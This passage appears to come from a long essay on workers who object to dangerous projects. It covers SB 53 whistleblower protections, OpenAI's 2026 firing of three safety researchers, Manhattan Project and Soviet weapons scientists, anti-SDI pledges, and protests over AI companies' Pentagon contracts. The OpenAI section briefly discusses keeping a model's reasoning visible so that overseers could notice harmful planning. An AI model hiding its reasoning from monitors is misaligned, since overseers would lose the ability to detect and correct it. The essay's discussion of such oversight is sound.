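California has since written part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that train the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger that could lead to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and doesn't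 have to show that anybody broke a law. The biggest companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and send anyone who reports a monthly update on what the company has done in response.

But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably wouldn't qualify. Employees also have to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law's AI provisions don't cover a post on social media or a conversation with an outside evaluator. The danger they report must also be specific, so a general warning that companies are racing towards superintelligence is unlikely to count.

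Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not become law. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers from AI to federal regulators, Congress or their own managers, even if the company had broken no law. Someone fired for reporting could get the job back with double the missed pay, and companies couldn't make workers sign these rights away.

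None of this applies to Coxon's case. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other in private. Legal protection also matters most to people who want to object and keep their jobs, and he had already resigned when he spoke out.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

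In September, an article reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated this as a possible leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats.

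The researchers deny breaking any rules. They had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible, so that people could notice if a model was planning something harmful. After their dismissal, they wrote to the board and OpenAI's safety committees, asking the company to keep that reasoning visible and honor its promise to let outside monitors in. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on the same commitments, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

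OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns. They declined to describe the breach because they generally keep employment matters private. They agreed with the three researchers that the whole industry should commit to ensuring that models can still be monitored, and said they were about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors.

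The public record gives OpenAI's account some support. All three had posted regularly about AI safety on social media for weeks without losing their jobs. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of his colleagues had signed the July petition, so if OpenAI wanted to punish opinions, it could have punished many other employees.

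That doesn't settle whether it was right to dismiss these three. An evaluator can't judge whether a model's reasoning is still visible without learning something about how the model works, so it was unusually hard for them to raise a concern without sharing a secret. They may have shared one, and OpenAI may also have restricted so much information that evaluators can't learn what they need to know. SB 53 would give them limited help, since neither METR nor Greenblatt is among the recipients it lists, although complaints they made to managers might qualify.

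In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In that case too, outsiders heard two accounts and saw very little of the evidence.

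Wang, Korbak and Balesni fear that the way OpenAI described their dismissal has already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. It could have this effect even if the company's reasons were sound. A researcher who wants to describe a risk to METR now has to guess which details would get her fired, and the safest choice is to tell it nothing. OpenAI could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing rules on what its staff may tell outside evaluators, and by letting someone independent examine the evidence against the three.

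## Scientists in state weapons programmes

The researchers OpenAI dismissed could give newspapers their side of the story within days, but scientists in secret weapons programmes usually couldn't. These scientists also depended on their governments for news of the enemy. Many built weapons because they believed a rival was building the same ones, so their governments had a good deal of control over when they would learn that the rival had stopped.

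### Rotblat and the German bomb

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team in early 1944. His version of the race argument was unusually narrow. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling that he had "convinced" himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. By that reasoning, they didn't need a bomb if Germany wasn't going to get one.

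Rotblat later wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today) that Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project as early as 1942. In the race model, teams that know more about their rivals can end up taking fewer precautions, but in this case better information about Germany would have removed the reason to race.

The Allies learned that Germany had no large bomb project in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. According to The New York Review of Books, James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat, who said that this was why he decided to leave. Many of his colleagues may not have heard. Stan Norris, the biographer of General Leslie Groves, says in a comment under Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to restrict the news so that the scientists would keep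 working.

By then Rotblat had spent months doubting his reason for working on the bomb. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The remark appalled Rotblat, but he stayed for about eight more months. Uncertainty about whether a rival could succeed can keep someone at work for years. In a 1998 interview, Rotblat said that the size of the American effort had shown him as soon as he arrived that Germany was unlikely to manage a bomb, but that he couldn't rule out a short cut.

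When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier alleging that he was a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily refute most of it, but he was vulnerable because he had broken a security rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because he hid his real reason, his departure could not prompt anyone else to ask whether the work still had a purpose. He apparently did not publish that reason until 1985, so anyone counting moral resignations from Los Alamos before then would have found none.

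Rotblat's career didn't suffer at first. Chadwick wanted him back at Liverpool, where he rebuilt the physics department. It suffered later, when he gave up nuclear physics for a post at a London medical college. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) reports Rotblat's recollection that Chadwick told him that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took the job. The society did not elect him until he was 86.

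Rotblat may not have left simply because his condition for working on the bomb had failed. Wellerstein heard Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argue that the project had really pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American citizenship. French scientists on the project wanted to visit their old chief, a communist, in newly liberated Paris, and the resulting quarrel between London and Washington gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone on his team who wasn't British. In his 2025 article, Brown calls the circumstances far more complicated than Rotblat's account, "but no less noble". In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat warned that he was leaving out personal matters of some importance. Perhaps Chadwick was relieved to lose a man who already wanted to go. But if Rotblat would have had to leave anyway, his case is weaker evidence of what people do when a justification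 fails.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had joined for the same reason didn't leave too. Among those with a conscience, the reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought that a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide.

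He had to rely on conversations from before he announced his decision or from long afterwards, because security officers forbade him to discuss it in between. But a letter from the time supports what he said about curiosity. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Edward Teller to oppose the immediate use of the bomb. Teller refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience. He also thought that making the bomb gave scientists no special right to say how it should be used. He believed the people as a whole should decide, and he wanted the government to tell them about the bomb, which was still secret.

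Saving American lives was a serious justification, since the war in the Pacific was killing people every day. Planners also had it in mind long before Germany's defeat. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes minutes from May 1943 in which a military committee favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. It also quotes Groves's record of a conversation in March 1945 about whether anybody was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said that stopping would make a "complete mess" of many things, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. He and an undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Many of the scientists thought the work was justified only if Germany might build a bomb, but the people in charge evidently did not.

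One group at Los Alamos did look for a new reason to build the bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* records how Wilson, a division head, called a meeting in early 1945 on the "Impact of the Gadget", to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him he would get into trouble with the security officers. About 20 people came, as did Oppenheimer, who dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. He argued that if the bomb was still secret then, and the army kept it secret afterwards, they would be planning a peace without knowing the most important fact about the next war. Those present agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

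Wilson called this "the rationalization" when he looked back in 1982. It depended on testing the bomb before the United Nations was set up, and within months that condition had failed. Delegates signed the charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and the work continued. Somebody at the meeting could have answered that the organization would not exist until October, or that any later peace would also need the facts about the bomb. But Richard Feynman's explanation may fit more people. Byers reports that Feynman told the BBC, rather ruefully, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

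### Dissent at Chicago

The best-known protests came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven scientists under James Franck urged the government not to make a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from the consequences for the United States, which would lose the world's support, start an arms race and spoil the chances of international control. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, reported within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

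According to Alice Kimball Smith's history *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), Franck had joined the project on the understanding that he could put his views to somebody at the highest level if the United States got the bomb before anyone else. His superiors honoured this agreement, but it gave him no power over the decision.

Szilard then circulated a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It got 59 signatures at Chicago, and Szilard rewrote it to attract more. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked only that, before using the bombs, the government publish its peace terms and give Japan a chance to accept them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard. The much weaker demand therefore brought a net gain of 11 names, although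 the two versions may not have had the same signers. The Nuclear Museum counts between 65 and 150 signers for all the drafts at Chicago and Oak Ridge, another project site.

The final petition is unusually good evidence that a condition justifying the work had failed, because its signers said so at the time. They wrote that they had feared a nuclear attack on the United States, that a counterattack might have been the only defence, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. But the bomb was nearly finished by then, and they objected to one way of using it. They didn't ask anybody to stop building bombs, and none of them resigned over the issue as Rotblat had from Los Alamos.

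That same week, the laboratory's director polled the scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gives the results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
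| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and don't use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have used these figures to support opposite conclusions. Mitchell combines the three middle options in *The First Nuclear Protest* to say that over 80% favoured a demonstration. But 87% chose an option that allowed eventual full use of the bomb, and only 13% clearly opposed any military use in that war. The most popular option is also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base with thousands of people in it. If Gizmodo's figure of 250 scientists asked is right, about 100 didn't vote.

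All this may have happened at Chicago partly because its scientists had more time. Byers says they had largely solved their main problems and begun to discuss the postwar world, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Chicago's younger scientists held seminars despite an army order to meet only in twos and threes.

They may also have had less to lose. The Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab* describes low morale in the laboratory, as the most important work was now being done elsewhere. By March 1945 every division had lost at least a fifth of its staff, apart from health personnel. People whose jobs are ending anyway risk less by signing a petition, but they have also lost most of their power to slow the work by refusing to do it. If the whole Chicago laboratory had gone on strike in July, Los Alamos could still have finished the bombs.

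The list of signers gives a small reason to doubt that spare time alone explains who signed. At least 12 of the 70 worked in biology or health, and health staff had been spared the cuts. They may have signed because they studied what radiation does to living bodies. But without knowing how many such people Chicago employed, we can't tell whether they were more likely to sign than the physicists.

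Some Chicago scientists were also thinking about their own future. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, describes a report they prepared in 1944 on nuclear research after the war, which covered government funding, secrecy and the role of big companies. One contributor, Lothar Nordheim, feared private monopolies and wrote that only scientists would have "real information and no direct bias". The claim of no direct bias is open to question, since the scientists wanted a say over the field themselves. That doesn't weaken Franck's arguments about an arms race, but it may have given his colleagues another reason to organize.

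The contrast between Chicago and Los Alamos may be smaller than it looks. Mitchell reports that Oppenheimer opposed the petition at Los Alamos, and nobody gave the staff there the Chicago poll. Historians have also found Chicago easy to study. Eilbert points out that its archives hold many scientists' personal papers, which attract researchers, and that this interest persuades archivists to spend more time on the papers. In his view, these papers lead historians to explain the protests by personal ethics and overlook the role of the institution.

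Signing the July petition was risky, though how risky is uncertain. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, found two official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date a signer left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

### Kapitsa and Sakharov

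In August 1945 Stalin put the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa on the committee that oversaw the Soviet bomb project. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and again in November, asking to leave. He complained that Beria had no respect for scientists, and wrote that a conductor should understand the score as well as wave the baton. He also thought that the country should look for its own cheaper route to a bomb instead of copying the Americans. David Holloway discusses the letters in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

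Stalin released Kapitsa in December and reportedly refused to let Beria arrest him. The following August Kapitsa lost his institute, officially because of failings in his work on oxygen production. He continued his physics research in a makeshift laboratory at his country house and got the institute back in 1955.

Admirers later said that Kapitsa had refused to build the bomb on moral grounds. His two 1945 letters to Stalin don't support this, because in them he objects to how Beria ran the project and not to its aim. But writing a moral objection to Stalin might have been fatal, so its absence is weak evidence that Kapitsa had none.

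Andrei Sakharov stayed in the Soviet programme for 20 years. He twice turned down invitations to work on nuclear weapons, but in 1948 officials assigned him, without asking, to a group studying the hydrogen bomb. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he says that he nevertheless came to believe in the work. He saw himself as a soldier in a scientific war and thought that the world would be safer if both sides had the bomb. He also admits that the physics was a paradise for a theorist.

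Sakharov could use the parity argument to justify his weapons work until both the Soviet Union and the United States stopped developing new weapons. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a modern hydrogen bomb that he and his colleagues had largely designed. But the United States kept improving its own weapons, so parity always required another Soviet bomb.

Sakharov changed his mind because he learned how little say he had and how much harm the tests did. At a banquet after the 1955 test, he proposed a toast to bombs that would explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a bawdy joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. He then calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, through cancers and genetic damage over many generations. By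 that estimate, earlier tests would kill roughly half a million people. He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm, which scientists still debate.

In 1961 Sakharov asked Nikita Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped to design the largest bomb ever exploded. A year later he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another, and he recalled putting his head on the table and weeping. His position inside the programme did bring one success. He suggested to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union accept a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, and it signed one in 1963. He was proud of this, though others had proposed the same idea and the treaty might have come without him.

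Andrei Sakharov lost his access to secret work in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. His worst punishment was exile to the closed city of Gorky from 1980 to 1986, which the Soviet government imposed after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan. By then the government was punishing him for political dissent in general, not for leaving the bomb programme.

Most of this comes from memoirs that Sakharov had to rewrite from memory because the KGB kept stealing the manuscript. Other sources support some of it. In 1958 he published his estimate of deaths from testing, and Khrushchev's memoirs describe Sakharov's appeal to him.

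### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then set up an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat to develop them in secret. Ken Alibek, a doctor who became its deputy director, gives the fullest inside account in *Biohazard* (1999). He says that when he joined, a security officer told him the Americans had signed the treaty too but were lying. The United States had ended its programme in 1969. The race argument therefore rested on a false belief for about two decades, much longer than in the Manhattan Project, and Alibek's superiors had good reason to keep him believing it.

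Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a business trip to France. He told British intelligence about the programme's size and its work on plague, and the British and American governments used his account to put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev. His defection was a drastic form of whistleblowing, since Soviet law allowed the death penalty for treason. He spoke little in public, and most of what is known about his motives comes from officials and journalists.

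Pasechnik's disclosures also gave Alibek a chance to test his belief. British and American inspectors visited Soviet sites in January 1991, and Alibek helped hide the evidence from them. In December he went with a Soviet team to inspect American sites and found no weapons programme. He resigned early in 1992 and moved to the United States later that year.

If Alibek's account is right, he is one of the clearest examples of a person who stopped when his condition for doing the work was not met. But the Soviet Union collapsed in the same month as his visit, which left him, a Kazakh, working for a poorly funded Russian military programme. His story also helped his second career in America, where he advised on defence against biological weapons. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and later histories confirm much of what Alibek wrote about its organization. Experts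 have disputed some of his claims about particular weapons, and nobody else can confirm what he believed in the 1970s.

### How newcomers learned at Livermore

All these men explained themselves after leaving or after a quarrel. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied people who had stayed. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he spent about two years in the late 1980s among staff at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons. He had campaigned against such weapons and expected to find conservatives who had stopped asking moral questions. Many were liberals or regular churchgoers, and some had opposed the Vietnam War.

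Few of the scientists had come because of a long-held belief in nuclear deterrence. They liked the equipment, the salaries, and the freedom from academic competition and corporate bosses. Once there, they learned to justify the work by saying that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, and that somebody who cared about peace could therefore do it with a clear conscience.

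Gusterson thought weapons scientists came to believe in deterrence through what they did as much as through argument. Government investigators looked into a newcomer's private life before giving him a security clearance, so the clearance marked him as trustworthy. Secrecy then separated him from friends and relatives, and he talked about his days mainly with people who did the same work. After some years he might help design a bomb for an underground test. When it exploded as predicted, he took this as proof that experts could control these weapons, and the experience made deterrence feel dependable.

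This resembles a rationalization, because the scientists took the jobs first and found the main reason later. But beliefs learned at work can be true, and medical students also learn much of their ethics on the wards. Gusterson describes how people come to feel sure, but his evidence can't establish whether deterrence works. He also had little access to the classified areas where the scientists spent most of their time, and the strongest objectors had probably gone elsewhere before he arrived.

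The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the enemy that had dominated Livermore's work. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratory turned to keeping old weapons reliable without tests. Its staff could reasonably say that Russia still had to be deterred because it had thousands of warheads, and their justification had never included a level of threat below which the work would be unnecessary.

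Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme until October 1985, accepted the justification completely but was responsible for some of the laboratory's sharpest dissent. According to William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992), he resigned as head of the programme because the laboratory's director had stopped him from correcting claims Edward Teller had made to the government about an X-ray laser for shooting down missiles, which Woodruff considered exaggerated. He stayed at the laboratory, in a small windowless office that colleagues called "Gorky West".

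### Refusing missile-defence money

The laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Reagan offered scientists the appealing justification that they would be making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Many academics thought that the shield couldn't work and that trying to build it would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles.

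In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. A year later the organizers reported about 6,500 signatures from professors and graduate students, including more than half of the professors in the top 20 US physics departments.

A public pledge deals with one of the difficulties that Glover and Parfit found in refusing alone. A physicist who turned down a grant could expect a colleague to take it, but with a pledge she could see who else had promised to refuse. She could also sign without having a security clearance, a secret to protect or a manager in the weapons programme. A physicist who studied distant galaxies probably gave up nothing by signing. Signers in fields such as optics and computing had more to lose, because the programme was an important new source of money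 for their work. The list of names doesn't show how many signers gave up a grant that they would otherwise have got.

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military software for years and had no objection to weapons research, was paid $1,000 a day to sit on a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on computing. He resigned in June 1985 because he had concluded that nobody could ever trust the software, since its first realistic test would be a nuclear war. In "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility" (1987), he wrote that colleagues had agreed with him but wanted to take the money anyway, because it would pay for good research.

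The critics' technical judgement held up fairly well. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, some of whose members worked at weapons laboratories, reported that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. The government never built the shield Reagan described, but the end of the Cold War and the cost contributed more to that than the pledge did. The programme's managers always had more applications from researchers than they could fund.

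## AI work for governments and militaries

Engineers at large AI companies seldom get to choose whether their work goes to the military, because they help build general-purpose systems that their employers may later sell to the armed forces. Physicists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, by contrast, could decline to apply for its funding. AI company employees can still object, and thousands have since 2018.

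### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and stop taking military work, according to Gizmodo (2018). About a dozen resigned. Google's response to the protest was one reason a former employee gave for leaving, saying they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

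On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not ruled out other military contracts. Google then published principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The petitioners got only some of what they had asked for, though Szilard's petitioners had got none of it in 1945.

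Maven continued without Google, and the data company Palantir became one of its main contractors. Someone who believes in replaceability could argue that the protest changed only the supplier. Checking this would require knowing whether Google's departure delayed the system or made it less accurate, and most people who know are bound by secrecy.

Microsoft's employees had less success that year. They asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, and it refused. Its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft should support the people who defend the country. He also applied the inside-influence argument to the whole company, saying that taking part would give Microsoft a say in how the military used new technology.

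### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the terms of the sale kept its technology out of all military and intelligence work. About 200 DeepMind employees, or 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

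In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. But Google already had foreign competitors when it adopted the ban. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner says can't be true. Perhaps Hassabis meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms, but a promise to do that is much weaker than a ban.

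Microsoft staff protested in 2025 over the company's sales to the Israeli military. In August, Microsoft dismissed four employees after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month later, it stopped providing some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, so the newspaper may have influenced the decision more than the protesters did.

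### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic already worked with the military but refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company until 27 February to accept its terms.

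Anthropic refused. That Friday the Pentagon said it would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using its products. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. The Decoder reports that Amodei told his staff OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic by signing *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter asking the leaders of both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The letter had over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By the following Monday, 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees had signed, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist,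 Jeff Dean, then signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees cheered the company online, but they were agreeing with their employer, not dissenting. Others in Silicon Valley supported the military, including Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril.

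The courts have disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. In August a judge in California called one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

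The Pentagon found a new supplier within hours, which is good evidence that one AI company can replace another. But the terms were not identical. OpenAI said its contract protected the same two limits, though outside analysts found wide loopholes in it. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of classified military work, but it may have made the two limits harder for OpenAI to ignore.

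### Google's contract and the people who left

In April 2026 about 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed a Pentagon contract anyway. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

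The letter eventually had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number on the Maven petition. Google's parent company had more than doubled in size since 2018, so the share of staff who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. This drop may overstate the decline in opposition. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees didn't know about the contract, because Google never clearly told them. An engineer who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. Google could also point out that its main competitors, apart from Anthropic, had accepted similar terms.

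Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thought that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen to a few people it couldn't replace. In his longer essay, written as turntrout, he describes collecting about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the agreement, and guesses from its weak terms that Dean never did.

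Turner resigned in June. He argues that if Hassabis's "seat at the table" was worth anything, it should have produced at least one binding limit. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine. Turner's standard is a fair test of the inside-influence argument, because Hassabis was supposed to use his influence on issues like autonomous weapons. But the test covers only one decision, and outsiders didn't see the negotiations.

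Dean left Google in August. turntrout praised him for keeping his pledge but admitted that no public information links his departure to the contract. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same week. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gives other reasons for the upheaval at DeepMind, so we can't assume that everyone who left that month was protesting.

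Sofia Liguori's motive is much clearer. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity more efficiently, a job she could justify by its benefits. The day after Google announced the contract, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter to colleagues, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several others had resigned from DeepMind or were about to.

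Some of those who stayed are trying to unionise. In a vote among DeepMind's British staff, 98% of those who took part chose to join two unions (Stan, 2026). In November the unions asked a government body to order a formal ballot, which would cover about 1,000 people (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google DeepMind says it has listened in good faith to supporters and opponents of the union.

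The DeepMind workers want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. That right would protect an employee if Google asked her to build a targeting system. It would do less for an employee who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, because the military gets a better model whichever Gemini project she works on.

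### What surveys of AI professionals found

Petitions mostly attract people who object, so they are weak evidence of what everybody else thinks. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed a broader group for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in the spring of 2020 and got 160 replies. About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

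Opinions depended heavily on the project. Each person read about one imaginary contract that their employer might bid on. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing to work on it, compared with eight of the 19 (42%) who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective. Both groups were small.

People who disliked a battlefield project most often said they would avoid working on it. Resigning, publicly protesting and publicly speaking out were the least popular responses. If real employees behave the same way, counts of petitions or resignations miss most objectors.

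The survey also suggests that the race argument mainly appeals to people who already like military work. Among respondents who felt positive about Pentagon projects, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to take part, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

The RAND Corporation ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. Nearly 90% thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies (Executive Gov, 2022), but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised (CSET). Many engineers therefore supported national defence but not every weapon, which was roughly Anthropic's position five years later.

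Only about 1% of the people RAND contacted replied, and only 4% of those CSET contacted did. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and the 2026 contracts, so they can't show what the people who train today's frontier models think of military work.

### Defence, democracy and precision

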